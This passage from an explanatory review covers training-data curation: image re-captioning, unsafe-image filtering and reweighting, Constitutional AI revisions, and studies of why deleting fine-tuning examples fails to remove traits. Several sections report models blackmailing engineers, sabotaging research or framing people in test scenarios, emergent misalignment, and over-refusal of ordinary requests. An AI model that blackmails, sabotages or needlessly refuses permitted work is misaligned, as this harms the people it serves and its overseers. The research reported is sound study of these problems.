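|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.7 | 57.3 | 37.7 |
| 10% | 69.2 | 60.6 | 41.1 |
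| 20% | 69.2 | 61.5 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

A small share of new captions gives most of the benefit for matching and does little damage to classification. Using only new captions nearly halves ImageNet accuracy. This may be partly because training on long captions prepares a model poorly for recognising short labels. The captioner also tends to omit names. In one of the researchers' examples, it replaced the web text "Western Kingbird" with a description of a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak. ImageNet has many categories for particular species and breeds, so a model needs those names.

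Most of the later tests used 20% new captions. On a set of city scenes with long descriptions, re-captioning raised the share of pictures matched to the right text from 53.2% to 85.0%. But GPT-4V wrote those descriptions, so the test favours a model trained on machine-written captions.

For image generators, the best share of new captions depended on the prompts. The researchers scored how far the generated images were from real photographs, so lower scores were better. With COCO's short captions as prompts, 25% new captions gave the best score, 31.3, compared with 32.5 for none. With detailed prompts, 90% new captions gave the best score, 27.2, compared with 36.2 for none.

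### Invented details and lost names

Captioners also describe things that aren't there. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) sorts these errors into colours, positions, numbers and specific features. In one example, the captioner added that some envelopes were probably for mailing, perhaps because "envelopes" and "mailing" often appear together in the text that language models are trained on.

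Zhang and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They had GPT-4o split 1,000 captions from each of several datasets into visual details and check each detail against the picture. The table compares Recap-DataComp-1B (the captions by Li, Tu and colleagues) with CapFusion (an earlier dataset of short merged captions) and Hunyuan-Recap100M (Zhang and colleagues' own dataset).

| Dataset | Details per caption | Details that are wrong | Captions with no wrong details |
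|---|---|---|---|
| CapFusion | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

CapFusion does well in the last column partly because its captions contain so few details. The share of those details that are wrong is more than three times as high as in Hunyuan-Recap100M.

To reduce the error rate, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter captioner on about 43,000 merged captions that GPT-4o had written and people had reviewed. The captioner then wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 pictures, and a separate checking system picked the best and worst. Further training made the captioner more likely to write captions like the best ones. The researchers balanced the lengths of the best and worst captions because the captioner might otherwise have learned simply to write less. GPT-4o may rate the resulting captions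 somewhat too highly because it wrote the first examples.

They also trained vision-language models on 20 million pictures with each kind of caption. The first column of results shows how often the trained model's own descriptions had no wrong details. The others show its scores for recognising landmarks and celebrities, and its average score across 20 kinds of subject, all out of 100.

| Training captions | Descriptions with no wrong details | Landmarks | Celebrities | Average |
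|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 68.4 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 36.3 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 29.7 |
| Captioner before the extra training | 65.1 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 40.0 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 73.9 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 43.8 |

The model trained on the least accurate captions made the most errors, at nearly the same rate as the captions themselves. It was also worse at recognising landmarks than the model trained on the original web text. The Recap-DataComp-1B model trained on different pictures from the others, which may explain some of the gap. The model trained on the original text did surprisingly well in the first column, probably because it wrote short descriptions with little to get wrong. After light fine-tuning, that model's score fell to 39.3, while the Hunyuan-Recap100M model still scored 71.9.

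Captions that preserve names from the web text gave the best results for landmarks, but not for celebrities. Even before the extra training, the captioner may have recognized many famous faces and named them without help.

Image generators pick up a captioner's weaknesses too. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often made up the species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the name was written on the picture, and DALL·E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species. Both the captioner and DALL·E 3 also often got phrases such as "to the left of" wrong.

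A developer may therefore have to choose between a caption that omits things and one that risks inventing them. As with rewritten text, precision is the share of a caption's claims that are right, and recall is how much of the picture the caption covers. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that both improve how well an image generator follows prompts, but precision matters more. For the photograph of Whitby, leaving out the cottages would probably do less harm than adding a lighthouse.

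### Removing unsafe pictures

Removing unsafe pictures from the training data makes an image generator produce fewer of them, but doesn't stop it from producing any. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same generator on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million pictures, with 0% to 9.6% of them unsafe, then used four safety classifiers to check 10,000 images from each model. With the same amount of training, the rate of unsafe images depended on the share of unsafe training pictures, not their number, so filtering out a given share worked as well for 8 million pictures as for 1 million. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

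Even when the researchers removed every training picture that any of the four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were unsafe. With real instead of synthetic training pictures, the figure was 23.1%. Some of these images may have been wrongly labeled unsafe, but the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, also contributes. Replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate by 8.7 percentage points, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in language models.

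Filtering out images may not reduce a generator's quality much. Zeng and colleagues cut the number of distinct images used to train their generator from 88.1 million to 4.4 million, repeating the remaining ones more often, and its scores fell only slightly. However, they removed images at random, while a safety filter removes some subjects more than others.

A filter can check the picture, the caption or both. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) checked both in the data used to train LLaVA, an open vision-language model. A text classifier flagged 892 captions as toxic, and a pair of larger models flagged 7,111 pictures. Together they flagged 7,531 different image-caption pairs, so only 472 pairs were flagged by both checks. Nearly half of the pairs with a flagged caption had passed the picture check.

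### How a filter changed the balance between men and women

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2. To train its classifiers, it started with a few hundred examples of each kind and repeatedly had people label the pictures that were hardest for them to classify. It set the thresholds for high recall, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

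To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated almost only men, while the unfiltered version generated some women. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

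OpenAI restored the balance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of what is left, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

For real data, nobody has a list of every group that a filter affects. OpenAI therefore took equal numbers of pictures from the dataset before and after filtering, and trained a classifier to guess which version each came from. The weight of a picture is:

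weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture gets a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. A cat picture gets (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75.

This reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give all the remaining ones, cats and dogs alike, the same weight, because they had all passed the filter. The imbalance would then stay. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would distinguish broad categories but not learn the details of the filter.

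Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The method doesn't bring back the lost pictures, and it leaves the original data's bias in place. The unfiltered model also drew more male than female CEOs.

Captions affect this balance too. Brack and colleagues found that models trained on the same pictures but different captions drew different proportions of men and women in various jobs. With detailed captions, the proportions were close to those in the training pictures.

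### Captions for unsafe pictures

Many captioning models have had safety training, which can make their descriptions of unsafe pictures misleading. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that such models typically leave out explicit details. If a filter missed a picture of a stabbing and the captioning model described it as "two men in a street", an image generator trained on that picture and caption could learn to connect harmless words with violence.

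The researchers wanted a model that could recognise unsafe pictures. They used one model to describe about 100,000 pictures and a second, Google's Gemma 27B, to make small changes that added what the first had left out. They trained their safety model on these captions so that it would learn to describe what is unsafe in a picture as well as to label it. This should help when the rules change, because a description stays correct even if a new policy allows the picture.

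To make a model's response to unsafe material more neutral, other researchers pair each unsafe caption and picture with a safe version, then train CLIP to treat the unsafe one more like the safe one. The two versions need to differ only in what makes one unsafe. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) found that many pairs in an existing dataset, ViSU, show different actions or settings, so training on them could also change how the model represents harmless things. For their own test set, NSFWCaps, the researchers started with ordinary pictures and captions and added an unsafe version of each. They plan to release the unsafe captions but not the pictures.

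## Revising the example answers used in fine-tuning

Developers can keep the user's question in a fine-tuning example and have a model rewrite the answer, much as re-captioning keeps a picture and replaces the text beside it. They can also delete the example or leave it unchanged, and a few studies have tried all three.

### Draft, critique and revision

In the usual method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it to address the criticism. It can then repeat the last two steps with another principle. The developer fine-tunes a model on many pairs of original questions and final answers.

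Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour practising the trumpet. The draft answer suggests ringing the neighbour's doorbell at six every morning and falsely telling the landlord that the neighbour is subletting. Following the first principle, the model checks the draft for anything harmful or dishonest and criticises it for recommending harassment and a lie. The model's first revision is "I can't help you harass your neighbour."

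This refusal is harmless but useless, and the user never mentioned harassment. Under the second principle, the model checks whether the answer serves the user's legitimate aim. It criticises its refusal for offering no advice, and writes: "Ask your neighbour when they practise and suggest hours that suit you both. A practice mute makes a trumpet much quieter. If that fails, check whether your building has rules about noise." The fine-tuning data includes only the question and this answer.

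### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method as the first of two training stages. The researchers started with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then revised each answer four times. Each revision used a principle picked at random from a "constitution" of 16, many of them similar.

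They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, so an early version like the trumpet refusal would have stayed in the data. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

Later rounds did not always improve an answer. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advises against it and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect. The fourth critique objects that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, so the final version no longer mentions that theft is illegal.

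Bai and colleagues scored each round of revisions with preference models instead of human raters. These models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because refusing to explain how to shoplift is less helpful to the person asking than explaining it.

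People compared the finished models by talking to two at once and choosing the better reply. They found the model fine-tuned on revisions less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful model, and more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Constitutional AI beat the model trained on human ratings on harmlessness only after its second stage, which trains the fine-tuned model further using an AI's choices between pairs of answers.

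Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without a critique first. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made almost no difference for large models. The critiques from a model with 52 billion parameters were often inaccurate or overstated. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, though inaccurate critiques are a poor guide to that reasoning.

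One aim was to avoid evasive answers. Anthropic's previous assistant often replied "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, because the people rating its answers had rewarded this. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and a model trained with both stages almost never was. However, the raters who compared the models were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, which favoured the new models over the old ones.

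### Later versions

The basic loop has changed little. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique includes a list of required changes, and the model must base its revision only on the critique. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces general principles with the articles of law that apply to the question. Two model judges gave the best safety score more often to answers revised once with these articles than to answers revised four times with general principles. The study didn't fine-tune a model on either set of answers, so it shows only that the revised answers were safer.

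The method may work less well for small models. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an attempt with Llama 3 8B led to model collapse, a breakdown caused by training on synthetic text.

Anthropic still has its Claude models critique and revise their own answers during training, as Fortune (2026) reports. The constitution is now a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. In *Claude's new constitution*, its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to write training data, including example conversations and answers.

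*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's most detailed experiments with such data. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The team generated similar scenarios, had Claude respond, and deleted the responses in which it misbehaved. Fine-tuning on the remaining responses, about 10,000 of them, lowered the rate only to 15%.

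The team then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be honest and to leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training and again deleted any bad responses. The best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3%. Claude behaved well throughout both datasets, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons, which deleting bad responses can't add.

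In an even better dataset, users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow the constitution, then was given the relevant section and rewrote the answer. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data reduced the rate to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The result is striking because the training conversations are so different from the tests, but it comes from one company's tests of its own models.

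### Unsafe answers: revise, delete or leave in

Kutasov and colleagues don't report a model trained on the unfiltered responses. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) give the clearest three-way comparison in *GR-SAP*. They wanted to keep a model's refusals from weakening when it is fine-tuned on harmless tasks, such as mathematics. In their method, the model writes its own safety questions and answers, which make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. A second model flags the unsafe answers, usually under a tenth of the total.

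The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over four safety test sets and five fine-tuning tasks.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unsafe answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers deleted | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Revision worked far better than deletion for Llama 3, but the choice hardly mattered for OLMo 2, which was already safe. Fang and colleagues argue that deletion removes the questions a model most needs to practise, which are the ones it answers unsafely. In their experiments, revised answers also made up as much as half of the safety examples, so some of the gain may come from showing the model more hard questions.

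Another weakness of the comparison is that the study measures harmful responses and accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks, but not how often the models refuse harmless requests. One of the answers that needed revising was Llama 3's offer to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, though many people would consider that request reasonable. The results wouldn't show whether revision made Llama 3 refuse such requests.

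Rewriting can also keep a warm tone from making a model less safe. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned four models on different versions of the same conversations. Training for general warmth made two of them easier to trick into harmful answers. Rewriting only the users' messages to be less agreeable recovered much of the safety but lost the warmth. Also rewriting the assistant's replies to be warm and calming made all four models warmer and safer than they had been before fine-tuning.

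### Correcting flawed answers

Public instruction datasets, large collections of example questions and answers, contain many poor answers, which developers usually delete. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, tried to reuse them instead. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 300,932 examples from five datasets. The same model then merged related low-scoring examples into new questions and answers, checked the results for missing information, and repaired them, producing 54,888 new examples.

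The averages below cover five tests, including the MMLU exam, which the table also shows separately.

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 46.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| All examples left in | 48.7 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 62.1 |
| Low-scoring examples deleted | 50.3 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| Low-scoring examples only, rewritten one by one | 46.1 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
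| Low-scoring examples only, merged and repaired | 52.2 | 57.4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |

Merging and repairing gave the best averages, but simply deleting poor examples gave better MMLU scores. Rewriting each poor example by itself worked badly. A developer would want to see the rewritten examples combined with the high-scoring ones, but neither rewritten set was tested that way. The averages are also close, and most of the models were trained only once, so chance could affect the ranking.

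The study also provides little evidence about accuracy. GPT-4o-mini rated examples on how rare, complex and informative they were, so a correct but simple answer could get a low score. When the researchers checked 30 of the new examples by hand, only 18 had answers that were consistent and faithful to their sources.

Worked solutions to mathematics problems can be useful even when their results are wrong, though developers normally keep only those with right results. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) fine-tuned one model on right solutions and another on wrong ones. The right solutions helped with mathematics, but the wrong ones brought broader gains on other kinds of reasoning. One likely reason is that wrong solutions still have many correct steps, as *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found. In that study, using more distinct correct solutions instead gave about the same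 score, 43.4 compared with 43.7.

Later training can also repair the damage from flawed solutions. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) added errors to solutions of school maths problems. The more solutions it corrupted, the less accurate the fine-tuned models became. The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens its successful attempts. This brought accuracy back almost to the level reached with clean data, even when every solution had been corrupted. Correcting solutions may therefore be wasted effort if the developer plans to use reinforcement learning anyway, but this method requires answers that software can check.

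### Facts the model doesn't already know

Fine-tuning a model on answers to factual questions can do harm even when the answers are correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model thousands of short questions about people, places and organisations, sampling 170 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown to the model if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

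The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to the test questions. A simple formula fits the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in percent. K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer correctly, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning.

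A true answer can be a bad example. Suppose an expert correctly names the designer of a small town's bandstand in a fine-tuning example. If the bandstand never appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model has nothing to connect with that name. It may instead learn to answer such questions with a plausible name, whether or not its earlier training included the right one. Consistent with this, Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

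*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives evidence for a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar ones the model has already stored. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many new facts of this kind. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so interference explains this experiment better. Both explanations could still be true, since the habit might matter more in other kinds of training.

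Gekhman and colleagues compared the three ways of handling unknown facts, using a dataset in which half of the examples contained them. Deleting those examples made almost no difference after short training, but prevented most of the decline after long training. The third option was to replace the answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results on the test questions, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

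| Unknown facts in the training data | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | Short | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Left in | Long | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Answers replaced | Short | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| Answers replaced | Long | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Replacing the example answers cut the number of wrong answers the model gave by more than half, but it also gave fewer right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for medical advice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but not for trivia questions.

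Developers can also keep the answers and change the training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reduced hallucinations by penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions, which still let it learn new facts. Freezing some of the parameters also worked, but stopped the model from learning new facts. KnownPatch, a method from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), adds a few familiar facts near the end of training. *PRISM* (2026) softens the training targets for the words that carry facts, so that training doesn't push the model to be certain of those facts.

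If a model needs new facts, ordinary documents are probably a better way to teach them. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude learned its constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. They suspect that the question format can teach a model to make things up when asked about a subject.

### Fitting answers to the model

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrite example answers so that they contain only facts the model already knows. In their method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5-mini splits each answer into single claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be fine-tuned then answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the example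 without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

The test used 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers, and a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The other methods tested were deleting claims to which the model gave a low probability, training on the model's own answers, and rewriting those answers to keep only claims that Wikipedia supports.

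The table shows results from having the trained models write short biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Low-probability claims deleted | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
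| Model's own answers | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Model's own answers, checked and rewritten | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write about half of the people. Deleting low-probability claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Deletion is arguably better for a developer who wants an informative model.

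In a further test, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known facts in the training answers. When the answers contained only known facts, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and 39.1% with only unknown facts. Halving the unknown facts made almost no difference, which doesn't fit the steady effect that Gekhman and colleagues found. All three training sets included the same 302 refusals, but the model trained on only known facts refused to write 214 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on the equal mix and 4 for the one trained on only unknown facts. Perhaps a model can learn when to refuse only if its other training examples never go beyond what it knows.

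The Recall Rewrite model is also more cautious about questions it could answer. On a test that mixes ordinary questions with ones about things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the latter, compared with 51% for the model trained on the original answers. But 37% of its refusals were to ordinary questions, up from 32%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. Its average on four general tests was only 0.9 points lower.

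Recall Rewrite never checks whether a claim is true, so it keeps false claims that the model has already learned. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each claim needs five questions and ten answers before the rewriting starts. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful for research than for preparing large datasets. A developer would have to repeat the work for every new model, because each one has learned different facts.

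## Why deleting examples often fails to delete a trait

Developers can try to remove an unwanted trait from a fine-tuned model by deleting the examples that seem to have taught it and training the model again. In several experiments from 2026, this hardly weakened the trait. Fine-tuning is still a sensible place to look for the source, because Google DeepMind found that its finished Gemini models behaved very similarly on safety tests to versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

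### Seven traits of Olmo 3

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a mid-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of one of the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuning sets. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

The study covered seven traits that were stronger after fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to 100 questions for each trait.

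Rosser and Lee then tried four approaches to training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. In the simplest, a language-model judge (Gemini 3 Flash) scored every example from −5 to 5 against a description of the trait.

Two of the other methods use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It learned to separate answers written to show a trait strongly from answers written to lack it, then scored the training examples. The second, the activation method, measures how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on questions that bring out the trait, then finds training examples whose activations shift in the same direction.

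The last approach, influence functions, estimates how the trait would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence of an example = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ

Here φ measures the trait and ℓ is the model's error on the example. The gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training on the example moves the parameters in the direction that reduces ℓ, and the formula estimates how much that movement raises φ. H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change, which determines how far the example can move them. Calculating H exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so Rosser and Lee used an approximation called EK-FAC.

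For each trait and method, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples, fine-tuned the model again and repeated the tests. They did the same with 25%. For comparison, they deleted equal numbers of examples at random.

For most traits, targeted deletions worked no better than random ones. The most surprising case was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, roughly 50, combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 examples chosen for their link to the trait did not make the model say this less often.

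In one other case, choosing examples with a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but probably because the training run had failed to produce a working assistant. The model's scores on all the other traits were also close to those from before fine-tuning.

Targeted deletion clearly reduced only one trait, refusal. The probe and the judge worked best for refusal, and the probe took much less compute than the judge.

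Rosser and Lee also tried editing the training examples instead of deleting them. They removed the bold formatting, but the fine-tuned model still used bold in just as many of its answers.

### A control in which deletion worked

Deletion may have failed because the attribution methods were poor. To check, Rosser and Lee made a dataset in which they knew the source of the trait. It had 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on risky financial advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts giving harmful answers in unrelated ones. Each attribution method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

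| How the examples were chosen | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all the risky advice and eliminated the misaligned answers. Its instructions were the same as in the main experiment, apart from the description of the trait. They may have suited this task better, because they told the judge to look for signs such as uncritical compliance and deference to the user, which have more to do with bad advice than with bold type. But the instructions can't explain the whole failure in the main experiment, because the probes learned from examples of each trait and mostly failed too.

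More importantly, the trait came from different places in the two experiments. In the control, all the misalignment came from one half of the data, and training on the other half alone produced none. In the main experiment, almost any part of the data could produce the trait. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides of political questions. If coding problems are enough to bring out a trait, deleting the conversations about politics won't remove it.

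Refusal behaves more like the misalignment in the control. It did not increase when the model trained only on coding or on reasoning problems. Refusal came back when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

In the control, influence functions removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method but left twice as many misaligned answers. One explanation is that some pieces of bad advice do more harm than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

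After the same size of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting 20% of the examples at random barely changed this rate. Deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each deletion was repeated with 12 training runs, so these differences are unlikely to be chance.

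Influence scores therefore contain useful information, and in this study they separated the examples better than a standard safety classifier's scores did. But the five-point fall is small. Training on only 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, so a filter that deletes a fifth of the bad advice leaves far more than enough for the model to learn the trait.

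A filter may not need to be nearly perfect if the rest of the data is good. The probe in Rosser and Lee's control left more than 1,400 pieces of risky advice in the data, but only 2.65% of the model's answers were misaligned. The harmless conversations in the data probably diluted the advice's effect. Paulo and colleagues' models, by contrast, trained only on bad advice. The two studies also used different subjects and test questions.

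Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from the Qwen and Llama families. Scores calculated with one model helped filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. A developer would get the best results by recalculating the scores for every new model, which adds to the cost.

### Traits the model already had

The main objection to Rosser and Lee's experiment is that fine-tuning may not have taught the model these traits. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes instructions, reasoning and an earlier fine-tuning dataset called Tülu 3. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, said in a comment on the experiment that a meaningful amount of this data resembles the final fine-tuning data. The model may therefore have learned how an assistant behaves before fine-tuning started. If so, deleting fine-tuning examples could not remove the traits.

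Rosser and Lee think this is the most likely explanation for most of the traits, and they have some evidence for it. The mid-trained model's answers often stray from the question, and only 14.5% of them were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning and 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Part of the apparent increase in each trait could therefore come from the model answering questions properly more often.

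To separate the two effects, the researchers made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," and, in another check, counted only its usable answers. These checks brought its results closer to the fine-tuned model's on every trait and eliminated the difference on some. A moderate difference remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught those three. Validating feelings is therefore the hardest result to explain, because it seems to have come from the fine-tuning data but persisted after the deletions.

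They also reran part of the experiment with a version of Olmo 3 that had been through pretraining but not mid-training. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. The two traits they tested were presenting both sides and validating feelings. Targeted deletion worked somewhat better than before, though still less well than they had expected. The improvement was clearest for validating feelings when they deleted 10% of the examples. Models that showed less of a trait were also often worse assistants, so some of the improvement may not be real. The reruns suggest that mid-training explains only part of the result.

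Another objection is that the title is too broad, because many people associate "data filtering" with pretraining, where Rosser and Lee agree that their result doesn't apply. Filtering pretraining data has removed specialist knowledge quite effectively, and a model that has never encountered a fact can't recover it from earlier training.

The result for bold type is the least secure. A reader tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold type from the right examples did reduce it in the model's answers. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding examples, although their description refers to the training data in general. Before fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee found bold type in 29% of answers (96% afterwards), while the reader found it in 69%, a gap that different test questions may explain. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong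 in subtle ways.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* compared deleting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples with replacing them, for three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first was date confusion. When asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model often doubted that the year was 2026. The second was blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and the third was negative emotion after a user repeatedly told the model that it was wrong.

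The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. One set contained the original answers, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it was trained on the original answers to the same prompts. With the other teachers, too, the student's rates broadly followed the teacher's. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

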